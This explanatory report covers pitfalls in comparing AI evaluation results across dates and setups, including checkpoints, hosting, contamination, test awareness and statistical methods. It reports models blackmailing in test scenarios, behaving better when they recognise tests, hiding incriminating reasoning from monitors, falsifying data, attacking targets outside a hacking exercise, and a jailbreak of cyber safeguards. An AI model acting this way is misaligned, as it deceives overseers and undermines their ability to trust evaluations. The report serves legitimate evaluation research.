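Readers also can't combine the two reports' results for Claude, because Anthropic ran its main behavioural tests without extended thinking, while OpenAI usually left reasoning on. That setting can change the result. In OpenAI's tests for scheming (deceptive or covert misconduct), Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without.

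Some findings hold despite all these differences because they don't depend on a comparison. Anthropic had to modify its blackmail scenario before it could test o3 and o4-mini, which then blackmailed someone in 9% and 1% of runs, respectively. Bowman and colleagues say these rates are not directly comparable with those of the other models, but the runs still show that both models will sometimes blackmail someone in such a scenario.

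## What changes between two dates

Even if the laboratory in the invented case had followed the March protocol exactly in September, with the same questions, prompt, scaffold, budget and judge, the two scores could still differ for reasons other than ability. The company might have changed which model a name refers to, or how it runs that model. The successor's training data might have included the questions, or the successor might have recognised the test. By September, evaluators might also know how to get better performance from the March model than its original score shows.

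### Two checkpoints under one name

A product name can cover several checkpoints, which are fixed saved versions of a model. Outside testers often receive one before the company has settled on the version it will release. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on its simulated networks, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the second of which imitates an industrial control system. AISI published the first results in April 2026. The second set appeared in May, in UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* These are the numbers of complete attacks, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt:

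| | Earlier checkpoint | Newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | None | 3 of 10 | None |

With ten attempts each, a rise from three successes to six could easily be due to chance. The Cooling Tower result strengthens the case that the newer checkpoint is better, since no model had completed that network before. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index, on which the newer checkpoint scores well above GPT-5.5 and the earlier checkpoint scores very close to GPT-5.5. The index includes AISI's tests, so it is only partly independent evidence.

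Some sceptics argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI thinks they weren't necessarily wrong, because several of the published results came from the earlier checkpoint.

According to Epoch AI, the stronger version of Claude Mythos that AISI tested is the one Anthropic gave its partners on launch day, 7 April. AISI's two posts therefore compare a pre-release version with the launch version, and they don't show that the model improved after launch. The publication dates obscured this, and Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported in May that the model seemed to have gained capabilities in the month since its launch. McFadyen and colleagues used the newer checkpoint in their study of token budgets, so combining their curves with AISI's April figures mixes two versions of the model.

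Developers' own tables can have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. Evaluators can ask the developer exactly which checkpoint produced each result. If two reports name different checkpoints, or none, it is safest to treat the models as different until someone has run both on the same items.

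### How a company runs the model

The same checkpoint can also give different results depending on how a company serves it. To save memory, a host may store each of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. This rounding slightly changes the model's calculations, and the errors can accumulate over a long task. A host may also accept less text at once than the model can handle, which forces the scaffold to delete or summarise its record earlier.

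If the weights are public, evaluators can run the original version on their own hardware and compare it with the hosted one. With a closed model, they can repeat a small fixed set of questions every week and watch for sudden changes in accuracy, answer length or refusals. A set of 100 questions would reveal a serious fault but would probably miss a drop of 2 or 3 points.

When a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, this happened on about 8% of the tasks that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran before launch, and the firm included those answers in its score. Vals AI, another testing firm, published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

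If 8% of answers come from another model, they can change the total score by at most 8 points. The effect on a safety evaluation can be far larger. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, so a test of hazardous biology through the public service might measure mostly Opus 4.8 and the filter rather than Fable 5.

Safeguards can also change without a new model name. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) lists a revision to one set of safeguards two days later. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic at first altered the query and steered the model without telling the user in a narrow set of requests about developing frontier models. After protests, it switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. An evaluator testing such requests could therefore have counted the affected answers on 12 June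 but not on 10 June. Evaluators should log which model produced each answer and, for a capability claim, ask the developer for a version without filters.

Sometimes a provider makes a mistake. AISI's experts needed six hours to develop the jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied stopped AISI from verifying the final ones, so AISI's result describes the safeguards before the update. OpenAI also corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the run. Evaluators should check for corrections before reusing a published score.

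Once a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer run these checks on it. So any bridging run, which tests one model under both the old and the new setup, has to happen before the withdrawal date.

### When models have seen the test

Contamination tends to favour newer models, because the questions have had more time to spread online and into training data. OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or new tasks and to test whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. A model that can recite a hidden file name has probably seen the task. But the test can miss contamination, because a model may benefit from a solution that it can't recite.

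Held-out variants, meaning unpublished questions that require the same skills, provide a better check. Suppose the laboratory's 100 questions became public in April, after it had tested the March model. It now writes 100 variants and gets these invented scores:

| | Published questions | Held-out variants | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| March model | 40% | 39% | 1 |
| Successor | 55% | 46% | 9 |

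The March model can't have learned the published questions from the April release, so the 1-point difference between its scores on those questions and on the variants shows that the two sets are about equally hard. The successor's difference is 8 points larger, probably mostly because it was exposed to the published questions. Its lead over the March model falls from 15 points on the published questions to 7 on the variants. If the March model had also seen the questions before publication, the 8-point gap would understate the effect of contamination.

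GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have seen the old software flaws in the test, so it built another version from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra still did better than Sol, so memory of old flaws can't fully explain its lead, though it may have widened the gap on the original test.

In safety tests, a published prompt may also make a model look worse. In 2026, researchers wrote 200 variants of a well-known scenario in which a model is pressured to help with insider trading. The variants had the same meaning as the original and were in four groups by length. The researchers ran each one 100 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4 never helped with the crime. Llama 3.3 helped in more than 85% of runs with the published text but in 1% with shorter variants. Qwen 3 helped in 0% of runs with much shorter variants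 and about 30% with variants slightly shorter than the original.

The researchers don't know the cause, but they suspect that some newer models have a blind spot for the published text because it was in their training data. Length is a serious alternative explanation, because Qwen 3, Llama 3.3 and some older models, including Claude Haiku 3, also did worse on variants about as long as the original. The dataset also carried a marker meant to keep it out of training data.

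Evaluators could test whether exposure to the published prompt affected the result by comparing that prompt with variants of the same length and content, and by including models trained before publication. If only the models trained after publication responded differently to the published prompt than to the variants, exposure would be the likely cause. Whatever the cause, a result from the published prompt alone is weak evidence of how Llama 3.3 responds to insider trading in general.

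A test can also favour newer models because of how its items were chosen. For one jailbreak test of Astra, OpenAI used prompts that attacking models had devised to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that this is part of the reason GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score lower. The same effect may have lowered the scores of OpenAI's models in the 2025 tests with Anthropic. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which helps show whether Astra resists unfamiliar attacks but doesn't remove the bias against the older models. A comparison is fairer if the attacker starts afresh on each model with the same budget. OpenAI's multi-turn test is closer to this because its attackers adapt to each model's replies, and Astra also did better than the older models on that test.

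### When a model recognises the test

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to sandbag (underperform on purpose). The context suggested that high scores might trigger the removal of the model's knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, the model still answered 99.6% of questions correctly in the main test and 100% in two others.

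Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of samples with the incentive, compared with 0% of matching samples without the incentive. In some samples, the model explicitly called the test a sandbagging or deception evaluation. The text that gave GPT-5.5 a motive to sandbag apparently also made it suspect a test, so its good behaviour could reflect either honesty or caution under observation.

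At most 0.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were wrong. Even if all the errors fell in the 48% of samples without clear signs of test awareness, accuracy in those samples would still be about 99%. GPT-5.5 therefore almost always answered correctly, whether or not it voiced suspicion. It may still have recognised the test in the other samples without saying so.

Models' awareness of being tested seems to be growing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which larger models were better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models voice this awareness more often as reinforcement learning proceeds, even when the training aims only at capabilities. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices it significantly more often than its earlier models.

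Measuring the trend is harder, as Apollo's figures in three OpenAI system cards show:

| System card | New model | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.1% | GPT-5.4: 17.3%; GPT-5.3 Codex: 11.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% | GPT-5.5: 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% | GPT-5.5: 27.7% |

GPT-5.5 has a different figure in each card. The checkpoint, the scenarios, the reasoning effort and the method of detecting awareness could all contribute. For Astra, raising the effort from extra high to maximum increased its awareness rate from 41.1% to 50.6%. The method has also changed before, when Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* revised the awareness analysis with better prompts and statistics after the card came out. Only comparisons within a row are reasonably safe, so GPT-5.5's 43% in the second card and Astra's 41.1% in the third are weak evidence that awareness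 barely changed.

A lower figure for test awareness may not be good news either. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI repeats Apollo's warning that Sol might be less aware of tests, or its awareness might just be harder to see. Sol also often misread the tests it noticed, and was completely wrong about the purpose of one sandbagging test in about 70% of samples.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers add or remove that awareness and compare the results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises two such experiments. Schoen and colleagues inserted thoughts about being tested into models' reasoning, or removed them, and the rate of covert actions changed. Abdelnabi and Salem steered awareness directly, and both the size and the direction of the effect differed between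 models. According to AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, suppressing the internal signals associated with awareness in Claude Mythos Preview increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse.

However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found in 2026 that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. Because the findings conflict, evaluators can't apply a standard correction for test awareness. They have to measure the effect of awareness on each model, and doing so by steering requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders seldom have.

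If awareness does make a model behave better, its measured rate of bad behaviour can fall while its behaviour in real use stays the same. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *r* its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and *u* its rate in the others:

measured rate = a · r + (1 − a) · u

Suppose two models both misbehave in 2% of runs when they recognise a test and in 20% when they don't. The older model recognises 10% of tests and the newer one 60%. Their measured rates are 18.2% and 9.2%, so the newer model appears to misbehave about half as often. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, both would misbehave 20% of the time.

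Evaluators can look for this by comparing only the tasks on which neither model voiced awareness. To compare Astra and Sol, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had both models write that turn while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, so Astra had 53% fewer flags. Astra also voiced awareness more often, in 9.6% of runs against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

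Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's lower rate, although unvoiced awareness might. The monitor may also miss more of Astra's misbehaviour, because it judges misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, the true reduction would be about 30%. Nobody has published the detection rates for these tasks.

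Apollo's comparison has a similar gap. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. But Apollo could not read Sol's reasoning, so it could not compare how often the two models recognised that they were being tested. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given Astra's high awareness of being tested and the short testing period.

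Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were simulated, the 12% rate overstates the danger to real systems. AISI is still investigating, and notes that models from other developers have attacked real systems after wrongly calling them simulated.

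Some evaluators have decided that certain results are too compromised to publish or interpret. Anthropic said it did not report full results from its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model clearly recognised all three as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that seeing much less bad behaviour in future models could increase its concern, because the models might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks that ruling this out requires deeper access to a company's internal systems than a normal pre-release evaluation allows.

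### When evaluators get better

An old score shows what evaluators could get a model to do at the time. In the invented case, the March model's rise from 40% to 52% in the September setup measures progress in elicitation. This progress matters for safety even if nobody is comparing models. A laboratory that released the March model's weights because 40% seemed safe can't take them back, and by September attackers can use the better methods too.

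Elicitation can improve even when a protocol appears to stay the same. OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, which its customers use. If OpenAI improves how Codex manages memory or recovers from errors, "run in Codex" means something different in September than it did in March. Evaluators can avoid this by using the same version of Codex each time, but the result is then a less current guide to what users can do.

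Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing software with Mythos Preview, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a better model from that of greater effort. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. The timing suggests the new model was responsible, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. On curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier tools were very good at finding flaws, but curl is unusually well audited, so the result is weak evidence about other software.

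Testing both models on the same day, with the same methods and spending, would distinguish between the two explanations. If the older model found nearly as many flaws as the newer one, most of the increase would have come from effort. Carlini and colleagues' crash test of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came close, matching the number of runs but not the cost.

Testing on the same day also gives both models the same judge, tools and web pages to search. It doesn't correct for contamination or awareness, because the newer model still has later training data and may be better at recognising the test. Correcting for contamination requires held-out variants of the test, and correcting for awareness requires comparing runs in which the models don't say they are being tested. If engineers developed September's methods on the newer model, they also need to tune them for the March model.

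The tasks also have to be hard enough to distinguish the models. On the six longest tasks in UK AISI's hacking suite, Mythos Preview succeeds every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 does the same on five of them, and on the sixth without the limit. Testing both models on these six tasks on the same day, without the limit, would probably show no difference between them, even though Mythos Preview is much better at building exploits.

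## Testing statistically whether two results differ or agree

Once evaluators have matched everything they can, they still have to check whether chance could explain the remaining gap. Suppose two models, or one model in two setups, take a test with the same 198 items. The first run gets 147 right (74.2%) and the second gets 159 (80.3%), a gap of 6.1 points.

If the evaluator had drawn another 198 items of the same kind, or run the same items again, each score would have come out slightly different. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For items that are either right or wrong, it is

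SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n the number of items. This gives 3.1 points for the first run and 2.8 for the second. If the evaluator treats the runs as independent, the standard error of the gap is √(3.1² + 2.8²), or 4.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the gap, from about −2 to 14 points. It includes zero, so chance could explain the gap.

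### Comparing the runs item by item

The runs are not really independent, because they share their items. Here is how the 198 results line up:

| | Second run right | Second run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First run right | 139 | 8 |
| First run wrong | 20 | 31 |

On 170 items the two runs had the same result, which is no evidence that either did better. The other 28 items changed. If neither run had an advantage, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Twenty-eight tosses split 20 to 8 or more unevenly about 3.6% of the time, so this paired test, known as McNemar's test, gives a p-value of about 0.04. The standard error of the gap also shrinks:

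SE = √((c − d²) / n)

Here c is the share of items that changed (28/198, or 0.141) and d is the gap (0.061). The standard error is 2.6 points, and the 95% interval for the gap now runs from about 1 to 11 points.

Pairing helps because both runs use the same sample of items. If the test happened to contain many easy items, both scores would rise and the gap between them would barely change. A calculation that treats the runs as independent adds the sampling error from both scores, although most of it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that the gain in precision depends on how much the same items are hard for both models.

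An evaluator can't run this test on the two totals alone. Scores of 147 and 159 could also arise if only 12 items changed, all in favour of the second run, giving a p of 0.0005, or if 90 items changed, 51 in its favour and 39 against, giving a p of about 0.25. The evaluator needs each item's result from both runs, with matching labels. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning, kept its item results but did not link them across conditions. It had to base a key comparison on averages from three runs, even though each condition covered 5,000 items.

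When only the total scores are available, a reader can estimate the paired standard error with a rule of thumb. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. In the example that would be about 3 points, so a reader could guess that a 6.1-point gap is borderline statistically significant. Wang's data come entirely from tests of correctness, so the rule may fail for propensity tests.

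### The benchmark's own items or similar ones

The interval of 1 to 11 points treats the 198 items as a sample from a larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's own items, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar items it could have included. An estimate of generalized accuracy is less certain because it also depends on which items the benchmark's builders happened to include. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication.

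Benchmark accuracy is enough to check whether a hosting company has changed a model, since the evaluator only wants to know whether the same items still give the same results. Most safety claims need generalized accuracy. For example, a laboratory that tests a model on 198 biology questions is worried about hazardous biology in general.

The two kinds of uncertainty respond differently to repeated attempts. Suppose the evaluator repeats both runs several times and finds that each score varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Repeated attempts then contribute 2 × 1.5² = 4.5 to the variance of the gap. The total variance is 2.64², or about 7.0, which leaves 2.5 for the choice of items. Averaging several attempts at each item reduces only the first part:

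| Attempts per item | Standard error for these 198 items | Standard error for similar items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.6 points |

Only more items can lower the last figure. But Wang finds that variation between repeated attempts usually contributes more to the variance of a paired comparison than the choice of items does, so averaging over attempts often helps a great deal. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models' scores typically have to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers this to about 8 points, and pairing with averaging to between 2 and 4.

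Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. In its simplest form, such a model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the item

where p is the chance of a right answer. The statistician assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve and estimates its width from the results. Averaging p over the whole curve gives the generalized accuracy. When the researchers applied mixed models to 22 AI models on three benchmarks, they got narrower intervals than simple averages gave. The narrower intervals depend on the assumptions, and an evaluator should check those before relying on them.

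The method also shows where the variation comes from. AI models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. On the table task, their results varied less between attempts at the same question than on the fallacy task, but more between questions. An evaluator with money for more runs would therefore gain more from repeating the fallacy questions and from adding new table questions.

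### How much one attempt can show

Many evaluators run each item only once. They can still calculate the total error for similar items, as in the example, but they can't tell how much of it comes from the model's inconsistency. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks that use a language model as judge, and uses three runs for that reason.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each of the twelve combinations, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If two models are compared on one run each, a lead of 2 or 3 points could easily be luck.

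Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, because the software and hardware that run a model are not perfectly repeatable. It also changed what the test measured. DeepSWE-preview, a model for coding agents, averaged 31.4% in one scaffold at its usual temperature and 20.4% at 0. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce error. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them. A single answer has a variance of 1/4, and averaging repeated attempts can remove two-thirds of it. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so repeating the question removes none of the variance, which is still 1/4.

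Smaller gaps between results take more attempts to detect. In a study of coding agents on one task, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting a model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, while telling apart agents that use the same model takes 39 to 113. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest gap that a test would detect 80% of the time from about 13 points to 7.5. The 7.5 should be about 6.8, because Miller's assumptions imply a variance between questions of 1/12, not the 1/9 used in the calculation.

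In safety tests, a single response can give the wrong verdict on a request. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open-weight models 876 harmful requests, each under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial help or compliance) changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority verdict of all 20 on 92.5% of requests.

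That figure combines results from different temperatures. When the temperature was held fixed, one sample matched the five-sample reference 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at 1.0. Some of the variation came from the judge, which occasionally gave different verdicts on identical responses. The reference also includes the sample being compared, which slightly inflates the agreement.

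Wrong verdicts on 7.5% of requests would usually move the overall refusal rate by less than 7.5 points, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Wrong verdicts matter more to anyone asking whether a model will refuse a particular request. They also matter in a safeguard evaluation, where a request that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

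### Related items

The formulas so far assume that one item's result doesn't help predict another's. This assumption fails when several questions concern the same passage, several tasks use the same simulated network, or a test includes translations or paraphrases of one question. Clustered standard errors allow for this by treating each group of related items as the independent unit.

Miller compared the two calculations on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

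In the example, suppose the 198 items are really 66 passages with three questions each, and the changes between runs have a correlation of 0.5 within a passage. The standard error then grows by a factor of

√(1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5) = 1.41

Accounting for the groups raises the standard error from 2.6 to 3.7 points and widens the interval to between about −1 and 13. The gap is no longer significant, although the scores and the 28 changes are the same. Repeated attempts also form groups, so ten answers to each of 198 questions don't count as 1,980 independent items.

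Evaluators can test their error calculation by running the same model twice and comparing the scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a test of whether models seek more resources or influence than their task needs. The test has 30 questions with six paraphrases each, and the analysis treats the questions, not the paraphrases, as independent units. Each of 40 model configurations took the full test twice. The two scores typically differed by about 3 points, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

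### When a test finds no difference

Suppose the 28 changed items had split 15 to 13 instead of 20 to 8. The gap would be 1 point and p would be 0.85, which is no evidence of a difference. But the 95% interval would run from about −4 to 6 points, so the second run's setup or model could still be 6 points better. Evaluators who treat a non-significant result as agreement will find agreement most often when their tests are smallest.

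Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models with its own measurements. None of the eight differences was significant, and Epoch AI concluded that most developers' scores align closely with its own. This is weak evidence about any one model. Claude Opus 4.1's published score was 1.7 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a standard error of 3.2, so it could be anywhere from about 5 points too low to 8 points too high. The eight results together are more informative. The published scores were 0.7 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of about −1 to 2.5 if the errors are independent, so large, systematic exaggeration is unlikely.

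A report of no difference is easier to interpret if it gives the smallest change that the test would probably have detected. A test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.8 standard errors. In *A Calibrated Instrument*, the smallest detectable change on the 30 questions was about 3 points for a model that already gave the aligned answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for less consistent models. On a separate set of 35 harmful requests, without paraphrases, it was 11 to 23 points. A model could therefore become 10 points more likely to comply with such requests and still appear unchanged.

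### Showing that two results agree

To show that two results agree, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. Before anyone sees the results, the evaluator must choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the decision, as Gringras did in setting a 2-point margin. The evaluator then calculates the 90% confidence interval for the gap and concludes that the results are equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two tests at the 5% level, one against a large positive gap and one against a large negative gap.

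With the 15 to 13 split, the 90% interval is −3.4 to 5.4 points. The runs would count as equivalent with a margin of 6 points but not with a margin of 2. The original 20 to 8 split gives an interval of 1.7 to 10.4 points, which overlaps the range allowed by a 2-point margin but extends well beyond it.

Small margins require large tests. If the true gap is zero and answers change at the same rate as in the example, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points takes

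n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.141 / 0.02² ≈ 3,000 items

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test. The 1.282 allows a 10% chance of failure at each end of the interval, or 20% in total. Halving the margin to 1 point would take four times as many items. With a 2-point margin and a true gap of 1 point, the test would need about 8,700 items. With 198 items, the smallest margin that gives an 80% chance of success is about 8 points.

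*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives tables of such requirements for common benchmarks, but its formula uses 0.84 in place of 1.282. In the example, it would give about 2,190 items, which provide only a 60% chance of showing equivalence. To have 80% power to show equivalence, Singh's counts should be about 39% higher. The published counts are right for a one-sided question. If a laboratory needs to show only that a new model is no more than 2 points more capable at hazardous biology, it can ignore the lower end of the interval, and 2,190 items are enough.

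Two results can differ significantly and still be equivalent within a chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used a 10-point equivalence margin to compare models' scores in the two languages. Four models showed significant differences of at most 4.8 points, well inside the margin. For a model close to a safety limit, a 10-point margin would be far too wide.

Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None of the papers stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equal performance. They also didn't release per-item results for the tasks behind the claims, so readers can't check the claims with a paired test, though some may well be true.

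Equal averages can also hide changes in behaviour. In 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, Singh found 145 with exactly the same accuracy, and in 128 of those the models got different items right. In a safety test, a compressed model might refuse as often as the original but comply with requests that are more dangerous. An evaluator who cares about particular items has to compare the results on those items separately.

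### When a behaviour never appears

If a model takes no harmful action in 198 trials, the formula for the standard error gives zero, as if the rate were known exactly. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate r could be. The chance of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper limit:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

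| Trials without an event | Rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 198 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A rate of 0.3% would produce about 3,000 events in a million uses. Comparing two models on rare behaviours is even harder. Suppose an older model misbehaves in none of 200 trials and a newer one misbehaves in two of 200. If both models had the same rate, both events would come from the newer model about a quarter of the time, so the result is very weak evidence that the newer model is worse.

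The limit also assumes that the trials are independent and that the evaluator catches every event. If the 200 trials are ten scenarios with 20 attempts each, and the behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, there are effectively only ten independent trials. The rate across similar scenarios could then be as high as 26%. If a monitor catches only 60% of harmful actions, the limit rises from 3/n to 5/n.

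### What a significant gap leaves open

In the example, the paired test gives p ≈ 0.04 whether the second run used a better model, a more lenient judge or a larger budget, because the calculation uses only the 28 changed answers and not the reason they changed. Singh changed the rule for extracting answers from one model's saved responses to GSM8K, and the model's score went from 23.2% to 56.6%. With 198 items, a test that treated the two scores as independent would put that gap at about seven standard errors, even though the model's responses were the same.

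More items make this problem worse. If a new judge adds 3 points to every score, the shift is about one standard error with 198 items and would usually go unnoticed. With 3,000 items, it is more than four, so the evaluator would almost certainly report a significant difference between two equally good models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found the same pattern in Chatbot Arena data, where ordinary 95% intervals became less likely to contain the true value as the data grew. In its safety and ideology tests, counting the choice of judge and prompt wording as sources of error made standard errors roughly two to three times larger.

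Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply this reasoning to scaffolds, using results from 22 agent benchmarks. They use the generalizability coefficient, the 0-to-1 measure that Gringras applied to safety scores, to estimate how reliably each benchmark ranks its contestants. Complete systems of model and scaffold scored between 0.935 and 0.994. The underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841, because some models suit particular scaffolds better than others. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability for models can rise only to

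M / (M + S/k)

where M is the variance of the true differences between models, S is the variance from how well each model suits each scaffold, and k is the number of scaffolds. If M and S are equal, two scaffolds limit reliability to 0.67 and eight limit it to 0.89. On the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, most of which had only two or three scaffolds, unlimited tasks would have added at most 0.097.

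A finding of agreement also depends on the setup. *A Calibrated Instrument* compares two versions of a small model, one trained on correct medical advice and the other on advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning switched on, the second version gave the aligned answer 1.2 points less often, with an interval for the difference of −3.2 to 1.4 points. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. The 1.2-point gap is also too small to attribute to the training, because the two versions ran on different servers, and an unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points when it was run on both.

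## Re-running old models to connect old and new results

Evaluators can find out whether a significant gap comes from the model or from the setup by doing a bridging run, in which they re-run the old model on the new setup. Because the model stays the same, any change in its score beyond chance comes from the setup. Adding questions doesn't separate the two causes. In the invented case, the March model scored 40% originally and 52% in the bridging run.

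If the developer has withdrawn the March model but the laboratory kept the old prompt, scaffold and judge, it can run the successor in that setup and compare the two models' scores. If the old setup is gone too, as it often is, the laboratory can look for another model that took the old test and is still available, run it in the new setup, and use the change in its score to correct the March model's score. This requires a rule for estimating how the change in setup would affect one model from how it affected another.

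### Converting a score with one reference model

Suppose a reference model scores 60% in an old setup and 50% in a new one. A withdrawn model scored 80% in the old setup, and evaluators want to know what it would have scored in the new one. Subtracting 10 points gives 70%, but this rule can't be right in general, because it would give a model that scored 5% in the old setup a score of −5% in the new one.

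Educational testers avoid this problem by working with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the logistic model that Keller and colleagues build on, the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) equals the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. If the new setup makes every item harder by the same amount, it lowers every model's log-odds by the same amount. The reference model's log-odds fall by 0.41, so the withdrawn model's should too:

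| | Old score | Old log-odds | New log-odds | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 0.41 | 0 | 50% |
| Withdrawn model | 80% | 1.39 | 0.98 | 73% (predicted) |

The logistic model describes single items, but a test score averages over items of different difficulty. If the difficulties roughly follow a bell curve, the average has nearly the same S-shape, and the prediction stays close to 73%.

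Chance matters more. With 200 questions, the error in the 0.41 alone puts the prediction anywhere from 64% to 80%. With 1,000 questions, the range is 69% to 76%. Comparing the reference model's two runs item by item narrows the range further. A reference model that gets nearly everything right is a poor choice, because one more mistake changes its log-odds too much. Going from 198 right answers out of 200 to 197 lowers them by 0.41, as much as the whole effect in the example.

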